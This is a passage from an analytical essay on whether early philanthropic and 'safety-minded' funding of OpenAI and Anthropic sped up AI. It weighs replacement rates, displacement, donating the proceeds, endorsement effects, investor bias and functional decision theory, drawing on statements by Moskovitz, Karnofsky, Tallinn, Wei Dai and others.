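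In the urn model, Moskovitz is claiming that some of the balls are small prizes, each of which pays for more draws. If small prizes are common, a lab rarely runs out of money, and $30 million from a philanthropist makes little difference to whether it succeeds. The critic replied that Moskovitz was mixing up companies that build products with existing methods and companies that try to advance the methods, and that only the second kind of work is so unpredictable. Vicarious is a reasonable answer to that because it is a research lab. But it is one company, and a board member mostly sees the companies that did find backers.

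A bridge round from investors would also have been difficult in practice, because OpenAI was a charity with no shares to sell until 2019 and would have had to set up the for-profit company first. That fits Moskovitz's prediction that the conversion would have come sooner. The alternative was to cover the gap with donations. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $40 million in 2018, so OpenAI could plausibly have raised $30 million when it had to, although it missed its fundraising target that year, which suggests otherwise.

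Moskovitz also had another source of money in mind. He wrote that "in theory" OpenAI could have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders, including Musk. Most of the pledged money never arrived. If it had been available, the grant would belong in the last row of the table and the critics would have no case. Moskovitz's error weakens the argument about the bridge round but doesn't defeat it, because OpenAI would have needed only $30 million from somewhere.

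### Karnofsky's comparison with another company

Karnofsky had defended the grant a couple of months earlier by asking what would have existed in OpenAI's place. In *Holden Karnofsky*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 3 January 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he thought about the risk of grants doing harm, and gave OpenAI as an example that people had raised.

Some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it advanced AI and created hype about it, which leaves less time to prepare. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but he thought it was only one consideration. He thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents. He guessed that another company would be doing similar work if OpenAI didn't exist, and that OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than that company would be. He called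 the question highly debatable.

This argument is about what would have replaced the lab, whereas Moskovitz's was about what would have replaced the money. Even if Karnofsky is right that OpenAI was better than its substitute, a funder can take credit for that only if the funding helped OpenAI to exist or to stay ahead of the substitute. Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the grant at effectively zero, and doubted that the grant had sped it up. If both are right, it was fortunate that the world got OpenAI instead of its substitute, but Open Philanthropy did little to bring that about.

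Karnofsky did not name the company he had in mind, and the comparison depends on which one it was. A commercial start-up with the same researchers and no charter might well have cared less about safety. But DeepMind already existed, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy had described it and OpenAI as the two labs it most wanted to work with. If the alternative to OpenAI was DeepMind with a longer lead, it is much less obvious that the leading lab would have been more careless. The substitute might also have been careless but slow, leaving more time to prepare.

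Karnofsky made a related point elsewhere in the interview, although he was not talking about the grant. He has compared ideas to ore in a mine, because the easiest ones go first and each discovery leaves fewer for the next person. Patel asked whether that implied that the second most powerful AI company would be right behind the first, in which case one ought to help the safer company win. Karnofsky answered that the metaphor means only that one miner's success makes the next miner's harder. "What's not true is that it doesn't matter if you do it," he said, since the first miner might get to the gold much sooner. The same reasoning applies to AI labs. Even if someone else would eventually have done everything OpenAI did, OpenAI would still have changed when it happened, and the timing is what worries people who want more time to prepare.

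He also said he was less keen than most newcomers to the subject on picking a favourite lab and helping it race ahead. He wanted developers to work together to avoid disaster. He defended the grant along the same lines, calling it "a completely different thing" from the question of whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of the grant had been about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions and not just about boosting the organisation. This agrees with what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017. His defence therefore rests mainly on the board seat, whose results neither he nor Moskovitz described in detail.

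Karnofsky's overall verdict on the grant is unclear because of a slip, either in speech or in transcription. In the transcript that the Dwarkesh Podcast published, he says he doesn't look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones", which contradicts itself. He probably meant that it was one of the better ones, since the sentence makes sense without the "don't" and everything he said just before it was in the grant's favour. Forum users copied the sentence as it stood, and one of them concluded that Karnofsky was very uncertain whether the grant had done good or harm.

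### Interest and hindsight

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and Moskovitz had reread messages from the time, so they knew far more about the grant than the people arguing with them. But their accounts are not independent, because Moskovitz's draws on his conversation with Karnofsky. Both also had their reputations at stake. By March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were out, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and people in their own movement were asking whether Open Philanthropy had helped start a race.

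Neither Moskovitz nor Karnofsky had an obvious financial reason to flatter OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a competitor. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and he has since gone to work there, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes. Still, people involved with one leading lab have some reason to believe that funding such labs generally does little harm.

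The messages Moskovitz reread are good evidence of how Altman approached Open Philanthropy. They may also show who else was offering money, although Moskovitz did not quote them. They cannot show what investors would have done in 2018. He was estimating that, partly from his experience at Vicarious. He said he hoped the grant had slowed AI down, but did not claim that it had.

He sounded less settled two and a half years later. In October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said he was an observer on Anthropic's board and had been an early donor to OpenAI, and that there was always a question of whether creating capabilities also means creating dangerous ones. He called this a "super real tension" that he did not feel he had resolved. He would have less reason to feel torn if he were sure that other investors would always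 supply the money. He could consistently believe that the OpenAI grant changed nothing and that his later involvement with Anthropic might change something, but he didn't draw that distinction.

In the same interview, Moskovitz discussed GPT-2, which OpenAI built during the three years of the grant. He said that researchers who thought its release was dangerous believed it had accelerated the race, not that the model would take over, and he called it "the starting gun". If the release did accelerate the race, it matters whether OpenAI would have built GPT-2 as quickly with $30 million less.

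Moskovitz had not been impressed by the models of that period. He thought they couldn't do mathematics and that the approach would never scale. When he later reviewed these predictions, he found he had been totally wrong. He had been investing in AI since 2012, so his mistake lends some support to the critic who said this kind of research is hard to predict. It also suggests that if OpenAI had looked for investors several months earlier, it might have met experienced people who saw no future in it. But a lab needs only one large backer, and by July 2019 Microsoft was willing.

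## How investors in Anthropic used the argument, and the fundraising record

Anthropic sold shares from the start, so who else would have funded it depends on what other investors wanted in 2021. Tallinn, who led its first round, has publicly explained his investment at least twice, and his explanation changed between 2023 and 2025.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

In April 2023, Tallinn said his investing philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups.

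Displacing an indifferent investor only helps if the worried one who replaces them acts differently. Tallinn passed up a board seat at Anthropic and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn wanted a director who would represent his concerns. Muehlhauser later left the board. By May 2026, the only investor with a seat was Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026).

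Tallinn told Semafor he had had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He said it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster. Semafor does not report him adding that the competitor was coming anyway, as a firm believer in the replacement argument would have, although displacement depends on that assumption.

Tallinn also said that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and he gave it credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, which it could have released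 much earlier. But he no longer believed that careful companies could keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

He said that owning the shares had not given him the influence over the labs he had hoped for. That is a serious admission for anyone who relies on displacement, because the argument depends entirely on what the better owner achieves. But an unsigned letter is weak evidence about a company's conduct, and holding back Claude may have mattered more.

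### Ellen's essay and Tallinn's defence

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, published a long essay arguing that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI while giving poor reasons to think they were making it safer. They had done so first at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then by starting a competitor. People worried about AI safety had helped them, with respected figures telling engineers to apply to Anthropic and sympathetic billionaires investing.

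Ellen saw the same pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders talk about safety, which attracts worried engineers and the first money, and the company later depends on a large technology company for computing power. Ellen said that the essay was not a balanced analysis. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong, but did not have time to go through them.

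Two passages that Ellen took from a book by the journalist Karen Hao are relevant to the replacement argument. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in ever-larger models until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic raised its Series A and Series B before that. Someone who left OpenAI with Amodei also told Hao that the cost of training leading models was going to keep climbing, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". If that is right, spending six months looking for investors would have hurt Anthropic more than it hurts an ordinary start-up.

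Tallinn replied in the comments that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He thought they usually implied, wrongly, that AI would not happen without him, or would happen much more slowly. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative scenarios he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it.

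Ellen suggested that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn said it certainly would not have been harder, and that Anthropic would have raised as much, perhaps at a better valuation. He allowed that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though this was unclear to him. As he understood it, Amodei and the other founders simply did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

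If the founders took a lower price to have investors like Tallinn, they were getting something that venture capitalists could not supply. With venture capitalists as its funders, Anthropic might have had just as much money but a more commercial plan, and it might not have held Claude back. Tallinn could reasonably count avoiding that outcome as a success for displacement, but then he could not also say that his investment changed little.

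His concession about recruiting supports the same conclusion. Anthropic was tiny in 2021, and a handful of good researchers could have been worth more to it than several million dollars. If some of them joined because people they trusted had invested, the same money from a venture capitalist would not have attracted them. Whether their joining was good or bad depends on what they would have done otherwise, which nobody in the exchange tried to establish.

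Ellen conceded in turn that venture capitalists were probably interested enough, even in the year before ChatGPT, for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars. Ellen also granted that if the safety community had refused to help, it would have alienated the founders and lost its influence and the profits.

Ellen then wrote that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. She proposed that investors who expect a start-up to do harm, but invest because others would anyway, should publish their concerns first, so that engineers thinking of applying can read them. Tallinn agreed that investing looks like an endorsement. This had made him hesitate, as it had Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest. But Tallinn did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

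### What venture capitalists did in 2021

Tallinn and Ellen eventually agreed that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, but neither named an investor who had offered it. In 2026, people close to the fundraising gave accounts that suggest the two agreed too quickly.

Anjney Midha, one of Anthropic's first investors, appeared on the venture capital podcast 20VC on 14 April 2026. The full title of the episode, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), includes the claim that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down. According to a summary of the episode, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Midha had introduced all 22 to the company, and most of them asked what GPT-3 was. Anthropic had hoped for $500 million but cut its target to a "seed" round of $100 million. TBPN Digest's *Anjney Midha on why he backed Mistral's $200M Series A* (2025), an earlier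 summary of a different interview, also reports that Amodei first asked for $500 million.

Neither summary dates the refusals. The $100 million is close to the $124 million of the Series A, the first round Anthropic announced, and investors were more likely to be unaware of GPT-3 in early 2021 than in 2022. So Midha was most likely talking about the months before May 2021. But Podcast Digest also says the round closed because Bankman-Fried and Amazon, among others, understood what Anthropic was doing, and Bankman-Fried invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Either Midha or the summary has merged several rounds, and some of the 21 refusals may belong to the Series B.

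Other people tell a similar story. Venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, Forbes reported, when it had no public product and no revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that investors did not then see AI as a very exciting thing to put money into. Midha's former employer, the venture firm a16z, wrote in its profile of him that most of the industry doubted at the time that scaling laws would hold. (Scaling laws describe how models improve as their developers add data, computing power and size.)

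All these witnesses have something to gain from their accounts. Midha's fund put a few hundred million dollars into Anthropic in 2026, as he said in Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, and his reputation rests partly on having said yes when others said no. Founders also like to recall how few people believed in them. Tallinn has the opposite interest, because eager venture capitalists would make him less responsible for whatever Anthropic did next. But Midha and Daniela Amodei were not arguing about whether effective altruists sped up AI, so they had no evident reason to slant their accounts against Tallinn.

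Midha also told Latent Space that some of the investors who refused had already backed OpenAI. They believed in AI but did not want to fund a rival to a company they partly owned, so their refusals are not evidence that investors in general were uninterested.

Nor do 21 refusals show that Anthropic would have failed, because a start-up needs only a few investors to say yes. Suppose every further venture capitalist had an independent 1 in 22 chance of agreeing. The chance of at least one acceptance in n more meetings would be

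1 − (21/22)ⁿ,

which is 64% after 22 more meetings and 90% after 50. The true figures would be lower, since investors who had never heard of GPT-3 were all likely to refuse for the same reason. The search would also have taken time.

One acceptance would probably not have been enough, either. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that the $124 million was 6.5 times the average Series A, which puts the average at about $19 million. When Spark Capital invested two years later, after ChatGPT had become famous, its first cheque was for $75 million. Razavi told Forbes that this was the largest in the firm's history and that she had written two long memos to persuade her partners.

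| When | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | FTX and others | $580 million |
| Early 2023 | Google | $300 million |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital (lead), Google, Salesforce and others | $450 million |
| Rest of the year from May 2023 | Amazon, Google, Menlo Ventures and two Asian telecoms companies | About $6.9 billion |

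Amodei raised his early money quickly, but from billionaires. Forbes puts the amount at $1.1 billion, about $400 million more than the total of the first two rounds, so its figure may include Google's $300 million. According to Forbes, most traditional venture firms still stayed away in 2023. Spark led the round that May, but Anthropic also listed Google and the investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom as investors.

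Anthropic then raised $7.3 billion within a year, according to OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.'s Hottest Start-Ups*. Amazon and Google supplied more than four-fifths of it. Defenders of the early investors can fairly say that big technology companies proved willing to fund Anthropic on a scale no philanthropist could match. But Anthropic had already used money from its first two rounds to train Claude, so Amazon and Google's decision to invest in 2023 does not show that they would have funded seven people with no product in 2021.

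Tallinn's comparison with other OpenAI offshoots has the same problem with dates. Such founders are in great demand today. Village Global's *Henry Shi on Joining Anthropic* describes former OpenAI researchers who already have five term sheets, or written offers of investment, when a top firm approaches them. Periodic Labs, co-founded by a co-creator of ChatGPT, has venture backing through Midha, who also led a $200 million round for the French lab Mistral, two of whose three founders came from Meta. But these companies raised their money after ChatGPT had shown investors what a language model could earn. Tallinn did not say which offshoots he had in mind. One that raised $100 million or more from venture capitalists in 2020 or 2021, before it had a product, would be much better evidence for him.

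Tallinn's and Midha's accounts also conflict about what the founders wanted. Tallinn thought they preferred to keep venture capital at a distance, but if Midha introduced them to 22 venture capitalists, they were at least prepared to consider it. They may have wanted some venture money but not too much. Or they may have turned to people like Tallinn after the venture capitalists refused, in which case his money arrived when other money was hardest to find.

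Anthropic would probably have raised some money in 2021 without investors close to effective altruism. Schmidt, who was not one of them, joined the Series A and might have invested more. It is much less likely that Anthropic would have raised the full $124 million that spring. The replacement rate for the Series A was therefore probably well below the 1 that Tallinn's defence implies, at least counting only money that would have arrived at the same time.

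### Where the displaced money goes

Even if venture capitalists had been eager to invest, displacing other investors would not necessarily have kept their money out of AI. A venture capitalist could have bought shares in another start-up, and a company such as Google could have spent more on its own lab.

The replacement rate, r, can be combined with a second share, s, for the part of the displaced money that goes into AI anyway. Without the worried investor, Anthropic gets r × payment from others. With that investor, Anthropic gets the whole payment, and other AI projects get s × r × payment. The difference is

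money added to AI as a whole = payment × (1 − r × (1 − s)).

The table applies this to the whole $124 million, for simplicity, although some of it came from outsiders.

| Replacement rate (r) | Share of displaced money that stays in AI (s) | Added to AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | $35 million |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $102 million |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | $91 million |
| 1 | 1 | $124 million |

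The defenders need the first row to hold, but it is an odd case because it requires investors who are certain to fund Anthropic yet lose all interest in AI if they cannot. In practice r and s probably rise and fall together. When investors are desperate to own part of an AI lab, someone else would have funded Anthropic, and those who miss out invest in a competitor. When investors are indifferent, little of the money would have been replaced. The third and fourth rows show that AI as a whole gains most of the payment in both situations.

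But extra money does not necessarily produce more progress. In a very hot market, it may mostly push up share prices, because the labs are short of good researchers and advanced chips. The displaced investor may also pick a lab that achieves nothing.

In an online discussion of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, one participant defended investment in Anthropic as diverting money from other labs. Another doubted that this had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise capital. The first participant agreed that the framing had been overconfident, and said that venture capitalists would probably have funded some other start-up that didn't care about safety, and that Google would have spent the money internally. They added that the other start-up might even have advanced AI less than Anthropic did, simply by being worse at it. They still expected that moving some of Google's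 and Meta's money and computing power to Anthropic was good on balance, but were open to changing their mind given better information about how Google divides its resources.

This is a reasonable defense of Google's investment in Anthropic. If Anthropic uses computing power more carefully than Google would, the world may be safer when Anthropic has it. But Google is so rich that it may not have cut its own lab's budget at all, in which case the investment diverted nothing. The defense also does not help Tallinn much, because an early investor who fills a round so that Google cannot join leaves Google with more to spend on its own models, which is the opposite of what the participant wanted.

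Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One said that if Amodei had told Moskovitz that Anthropic would avoid getting a meaningful lead, and had told other investors that it hoped to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, one of the statements must have been a lie. Others answered that both could be true, because Anthropic might aim to outpace newcomers while staying level with OpenAI. They could not settle the question because they were working from reports of private conversations and of a pitch to investors. The question matters for displacement because a careful shareholder who relies on an informal understanding they cannot enforce may end up with much the same company as a careless one.

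### Spending the proceeds on safety

Tallinn's 2025 defence relies less than his 2023 account on influence over Anthropic and more on what he does with the returns. A venture firm would have paid its profits to its own investors. Tallinn gives to AI safety, so his donations could be hard to replace even if another investor would have bought his shares. His other reasons for the policy were that his giving rises with his wealth and that he thinks it is needed more in worlds where AI moves faster.

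The second of these is a form of hedging. A donor might choose between an ordinary fund that will be worth $20 million whatever happens and AI shares that will be worth $38 million if AI moves fast and $2 million if it stalls. If both outcomes are equally likely, each choice is worth $20 million on average. But if a safety dollar does three times as much good when AI moves fast as when it stalls, the shares do about 45% more good than the fund, because they pay out when the money is most useful.

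That is a good reason to own AI shares, but a weaker reason to buy them from a start-up. Someone who buys Google or Nvidia shares on the stock market gets some of the same hedge, and the money goes to another shareholder instead of to a lab. Tallinn could correctly answer that no listed company was likely to grow as much as Anthropic, whose value reached $965 billion in May 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). A 1% stake at that valuation would be worth $9.65 billion, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does part of his giving, made $41 million in grants in 2024.

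With returns like these, the policy can look good even if the investment did some harm, but the return and the harm are linked. If half of a $1 million investment would have come from other investors anyway, it added $500,000 to Anthropic. If it then grew a hundredfold, the donor has $100 million for safety, and to offset the harm, each of those dollars needs to do only 1/200 as much good as each added dollar did harm. But the investment grows a hundredfold only if Anthropic becomes one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, which is also the case in which helping it to start did the most to speed up AI.

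Ellen asked Tallinn whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the extra development and competition. Tallinn agreed that this was a real question. He said that uncertainty about whether something does more good than harm came up repeatedly in his fund's debates.

The donations also have to arrive in time, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. When asked in 2025 whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic, Tallinn called illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and said his policy does not work too well if very powerful AI is coming very soon. Sales were possible, though. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024, according to Fortune. A stock market listing would be a larger opportunity to sell. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still planning to list later that year, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's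 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The article cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and said Coefficient Giving was likely to be one of the main organisations handling that money.

Moskovitz is in a similar position to Tallinn but has not defended his investment in as much detail. Ellen wrote that Karnofsky, whose wife is one of Anthropic's founders, advised Moskovitz to invest. Tallinn is confident that the money would have come anyway, whereas Moskovitz remarked in 2025 on an unresolved tension between building AI and making it dangerous.

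## Objections that hold even if the money was replaceable

Even if Tallinn is right, and Anthropic would have raised the same sum at the same time from investors outside effective altruism, critics could still object to his investment. His name may have helped Anthropic apart from his money, and owning shares may have changed what he was willing to say about the company. He and other investors worried about AI may also have each assumed that the replacement money would come from the others. And some people think it is wrong to fund something harmful even if someone else would.

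### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He gave his reasons in 2025, in an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to have companies develop advanced AI while selling shares to investors worldwide. Anthropic was then planning a round at a $170 billion valuation.

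Dai wanted to avoid adding to the danger from AI, but he worried less about his money than about the signal it would send. He did not want to suggest that another AI lab was a good idea for safety, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He said Anthropic had invited several effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community strongly interested in AI risk), apparently to gain their implicit endorsement.

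That "apparently" marks an inference. Dai had considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembered it, investors like him would have put their money into a separate investment vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying much about AI. He was told that start-ups commonly do this, which he believed, but he noted that some vehicles pass the votes on to their investors. Investors without votes can't oversee much, so the arrangement fits his theory better than the kinder one. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic wanted sympathetic investors and a short list of shareholders.

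Somebody asked Dai for proof that he had refused out of concern about AI rather than because he expected a poor return. The earliest evidence he could offer was a comment from 2023. He said he had kept quiet until then because he had formed his view of Dario Amodei from a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute", and thought it bad manners to discuss it in public. His account dates from about two years after the decision, like most of the testimony about these payments.

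Dai also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. Another reader later asked whether he regretted missing a 350-fold return, which could have done a lot of good. He did not, partly because he had often regretted his attempts to fund others and finds it hard to identify people or projects that he is confident won't do more harm than good. At least for donors who share his doubts, this counts against Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, because donations that might themselves do harm can't be relied on to offset any harm done by the investment.

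### Investing and disagreeing in public

One participant told Dai that it seemed fine to invest and then state his views publicly, including that the investment was not an endorsement. His stake would have been trivial compared with Anthropic's other funding. Nearly all the other investors would have ignored his decision, and the founders would have ended up just as rich. The participant thought Dai had already shown his sincerity and warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to avoid anything tainted.

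Another participant gave four reasons for disagreeing. One was that early investors make much more difference than later ones, which would mean the money was not replaceable. The other three, about recruits, silence and bias, apply even if other investors would have replaced all the money.

The critic claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff worked there because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. The critic inferred that a very large part of the company's value depended on that endorsement, and that more investment from such people would have strengthened it. Hoffman had made a similar point about OpenAI in 2017. Tallinn thought it plausible that the investors' names helped with recruiting, but the critic's claim about most of the early staff is much stronger, and the critic offered no evidence for it. Some of the early staff had worked with the founders at OpenAI and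 may have followed them for that reason alone.

Endorsements can also be replaceable. If nine respected people have already invested, a tenth name adds little, so Dai's would probably have made less difference than that of Tallinn, who led the round. Whether a stronger endorsement is bad depends on the lab. If Anthropic uses good researchers more safely than its rivals would, helping it recruit them is a benefit.

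The critic also doubted that an investor could call Anthropic bad for the world and keep investing. They argued that a company will at least exclude such a person from later rounds, and that it implicitly asks its investors not to criticize it. The public record is mixed. Tallinn and Moskovitz both voiced doubts after investing, but neither called the company a mistake, and neither has said whether speaking up had consequences for him.

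The evidence about employees is better. Oliver Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that, based on private information, he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. He was also confident that it had offered at least one of them a significant financial incentive to agree. If so, Anthropic may want silence from its shareholders too, but that is a guess.

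The critic's last reason was that a stake biases its holder. An investor who criticises Anthropic, or lobbies for a law that would reduce its value, loses money by doing so. The investor also spends time among people who have reason to pressure them. As the company grows, the temptation to keep quiet increases, and so does the public's need for honest critics. Someone who put $1 million into the first round at a valuation of $1 billion owned 0.1% of the company. At a valuation of $170 billion, that stake is worth $170 million, ignoring dilution by later rounds. If a new safety law lowered Anthropic's value by 2%, the investor would lose $3.4 million, more than three times the original investment.

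The replacement argument does not answer this objection. A venture capitalist who took Tallinn's place would have the same bias, but few people look to venture capitalists for warnings about AI. The objection also depends less than the others on whether Anthropic is good or bad, because a biased adviser is a problem for anyone still trying to find out which it is.

Shareholders can try to limit the bias. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new employee promised to try to live in a way that would make it easy to leave the company or see its shares lose value, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why someone whose work included evaluating Claude's character would accept shares at all. Investors hold shares by definition, but they can pledge to give the profits away. That removes the personal gain, but a donor counting on Anthropic's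 shares to fund safety research still wants the price to rise.

The critic thought these problems could be solved. They knew of at least one investor in Anthropic and similar companies who had plausibly made the right choice, but thought the vast majority of such investors had done nothing to counteract the problems and had simply caused harm.

### Ten investors who each expect the others to pay

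People estimate a replacement rate by taking everyone else's choices as given. This can mislead them if everyone else is making the same estimate.

Suppose a lab needs $10 million and only ten investors are interested, all of them worried and each able to supply the full amount. The lab asks them one at a time until somebody agrees. Each investor thinks that each of the other nine has a 50% chance of saying yes. The chance that all nine would refuse is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, so each investor puts the chance of being replaced at 99.8% and concludes that paying would add only about $20,000 to the lab's expected funding. Whoever pays can say this sincerely, but the ten investors together decide whether the lab gets $10 million or nothing.

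Functional decision theory (FDT) is one way of dealing with such cases. An investor who follows the more familiar causal decision theory asks what will happen if she pays, given what the others are going to do. An investor who follows FDT chooses as if setting the policy of everyone who reasons the same way, so she compares what will happen if they all pay with what will happen if they all refuse. The idea is that identical reasoning from identical facts gives identical answers, as it does with two calculators of the same model. If one investor is an exact copy of another, the first can't sensibly imagine refusing while the second pays.

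The effect of refusing then depends on how many of the other nine decide the same way. Each of the rest still has a 50% chance of agreeing. In the last column, outside investors also have a 90% chance of supplying the money if all ten refuse.

| Others who decide the same way | Average added by paying, no outsiders | Average added by paying, with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About $20,000 | About $2,000 |
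| 5 | $625,000 | $62,500 |
| 8 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 9 | $10 million | $1 million |

The argument about policies is strongest when an investor's likely replacements are other worried investors, and much weaker when the replacements are venture capitalists, who will not refuse just because Tallinn does. If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would certainly have funded Anthropic, no common policy among effective altruists could have prevented it from getting the money. But many venture capitalists seem to have been reluctant in 2021, and Tallinn and Moskovitz, who both joined the Series A, might each have regarded the other as his replacement.

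Tallinn nevertheless accepted that investing in AI while worrying about it is open to "fair criticism from the FDT perspective", and cited Dai's refusal as an example. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed policies similar to his own. He later explained that he uses "FDT" (functional decision theory) loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like oneself, rather than about single acts. He thought it plausible that he and Dai belonged to the same reference class, or group of similar people.

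Dai did not want this defence of his decision. He said he was very confused about how to apply FDT and related theories in practice, and that he relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that human decisions are hardly correlated in the way FDT requires. He suspected that if somebody worked out the mathematics, the reference class for a typical human decision would be tiny and consist basically of copies of the same person in other possible universes. People differ in their risk tolerance, moral views, spending and giving habits, and intuitions about AI and other people's intentions, and all of these affect what they decide.

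If Dai is right, real investors belong in the top row of the table. His own case is some evidence for this. He and Tallinn shared many worries about AI and received much the same offer, but Dai refused it and Tallinn invested.

Another participant pointed out that FDT can connect a person only with others who also believe in it. Someone who refuses because of FDT would have paid without it. Investors who have never heard of the theory don't reason that way, so they will pay as before. Somebody else thought a version of FDT with degrees of similarity should match people's intuitions better. That might put investors in the middle rows, but nobody in the discussion worked out how to measure the similarity.

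Ordinary game theory can capture much of the argument without any of this. Suppose each of the ten investors believes that the lab will do 5 units of harm if anyone funds it, and that the profits would do 2 units of good if spent on safety. An investor who is sure somebody else will pay should invest, because a total of −3 is better than −5. An investor who is sure nobody else will pay should refuse, because 0 is better than −3. So there are two stable outcomes, in which no investor does better by switching alone. Either all ten are willing to pay because they expect the others to pay, or all ten refuse because they expect the others to refuse.

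To get from the first outcome to the second, the investors need to talk to each other and believe what they hear, but they don't need to be copies of each other. Ellen suggested to Tallinn that it would have been better to coordinate so as not to help another company get started. The people concerned were in contact. Tallinn had a call about investing with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around that time, although he did not mention any attempt to organise a joint refusal.

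This argument also depends on whether outsiders would pay. With these numbers, refusing is the better choice only if the chance that they would is below 60%. Above that, even investors who trust each other completely are better off taking the shares.

The question "What if everyone did that?" is an older and simpler version of the policy argument. Glover considered it as a reply to the scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. He was not persuaded, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a complete description must include every feature that affects the consequences. The question then becomes what would happen if all suitably qualified scientists took such jobs whenever an equally good candidate was waiting, and the answer is the same as for one scientist.

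People can avoid this result by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, but Glover thought that was dangerous. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country did so may be destroyed by one that doesn't. Defenders of displacement have a similar but less dramatic worry, that careful investors will all stay out and leave the labs to careless ones.

His scientist differs in one way from the cases that the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) described, in which many people's acts add up to a bad result but no single act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. The ten investors are in a more hopeful position, because if nine refuse, the tenth's choice decides the outcome.

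### Taking part in a harm

Some critics object mainly to the act of investing rather than to its consequences. In the forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, one commenter called it "altruistically very bad" to buy shares in companies because one expects them to profit from an action with a significant chance of ending the world. Another commenter replied by quoting the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who advised against investing in an AI company that could plausibly be short of funds. He argued that new money makes the company more ambitious and speeds up AI. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address the first commenter's complaint, which would apply equally to shares in a company with more cash than it can spend.

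One objection is about complicity, which means taking part in somebody else's wrong. Most people recognise it in extreme cases. Glover remarked that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer, but that we would not take very seriously the excuse from either that someone else would do it anyway. He found it surprisingly hard to explain why, at least for anyone who judges acts by their results.

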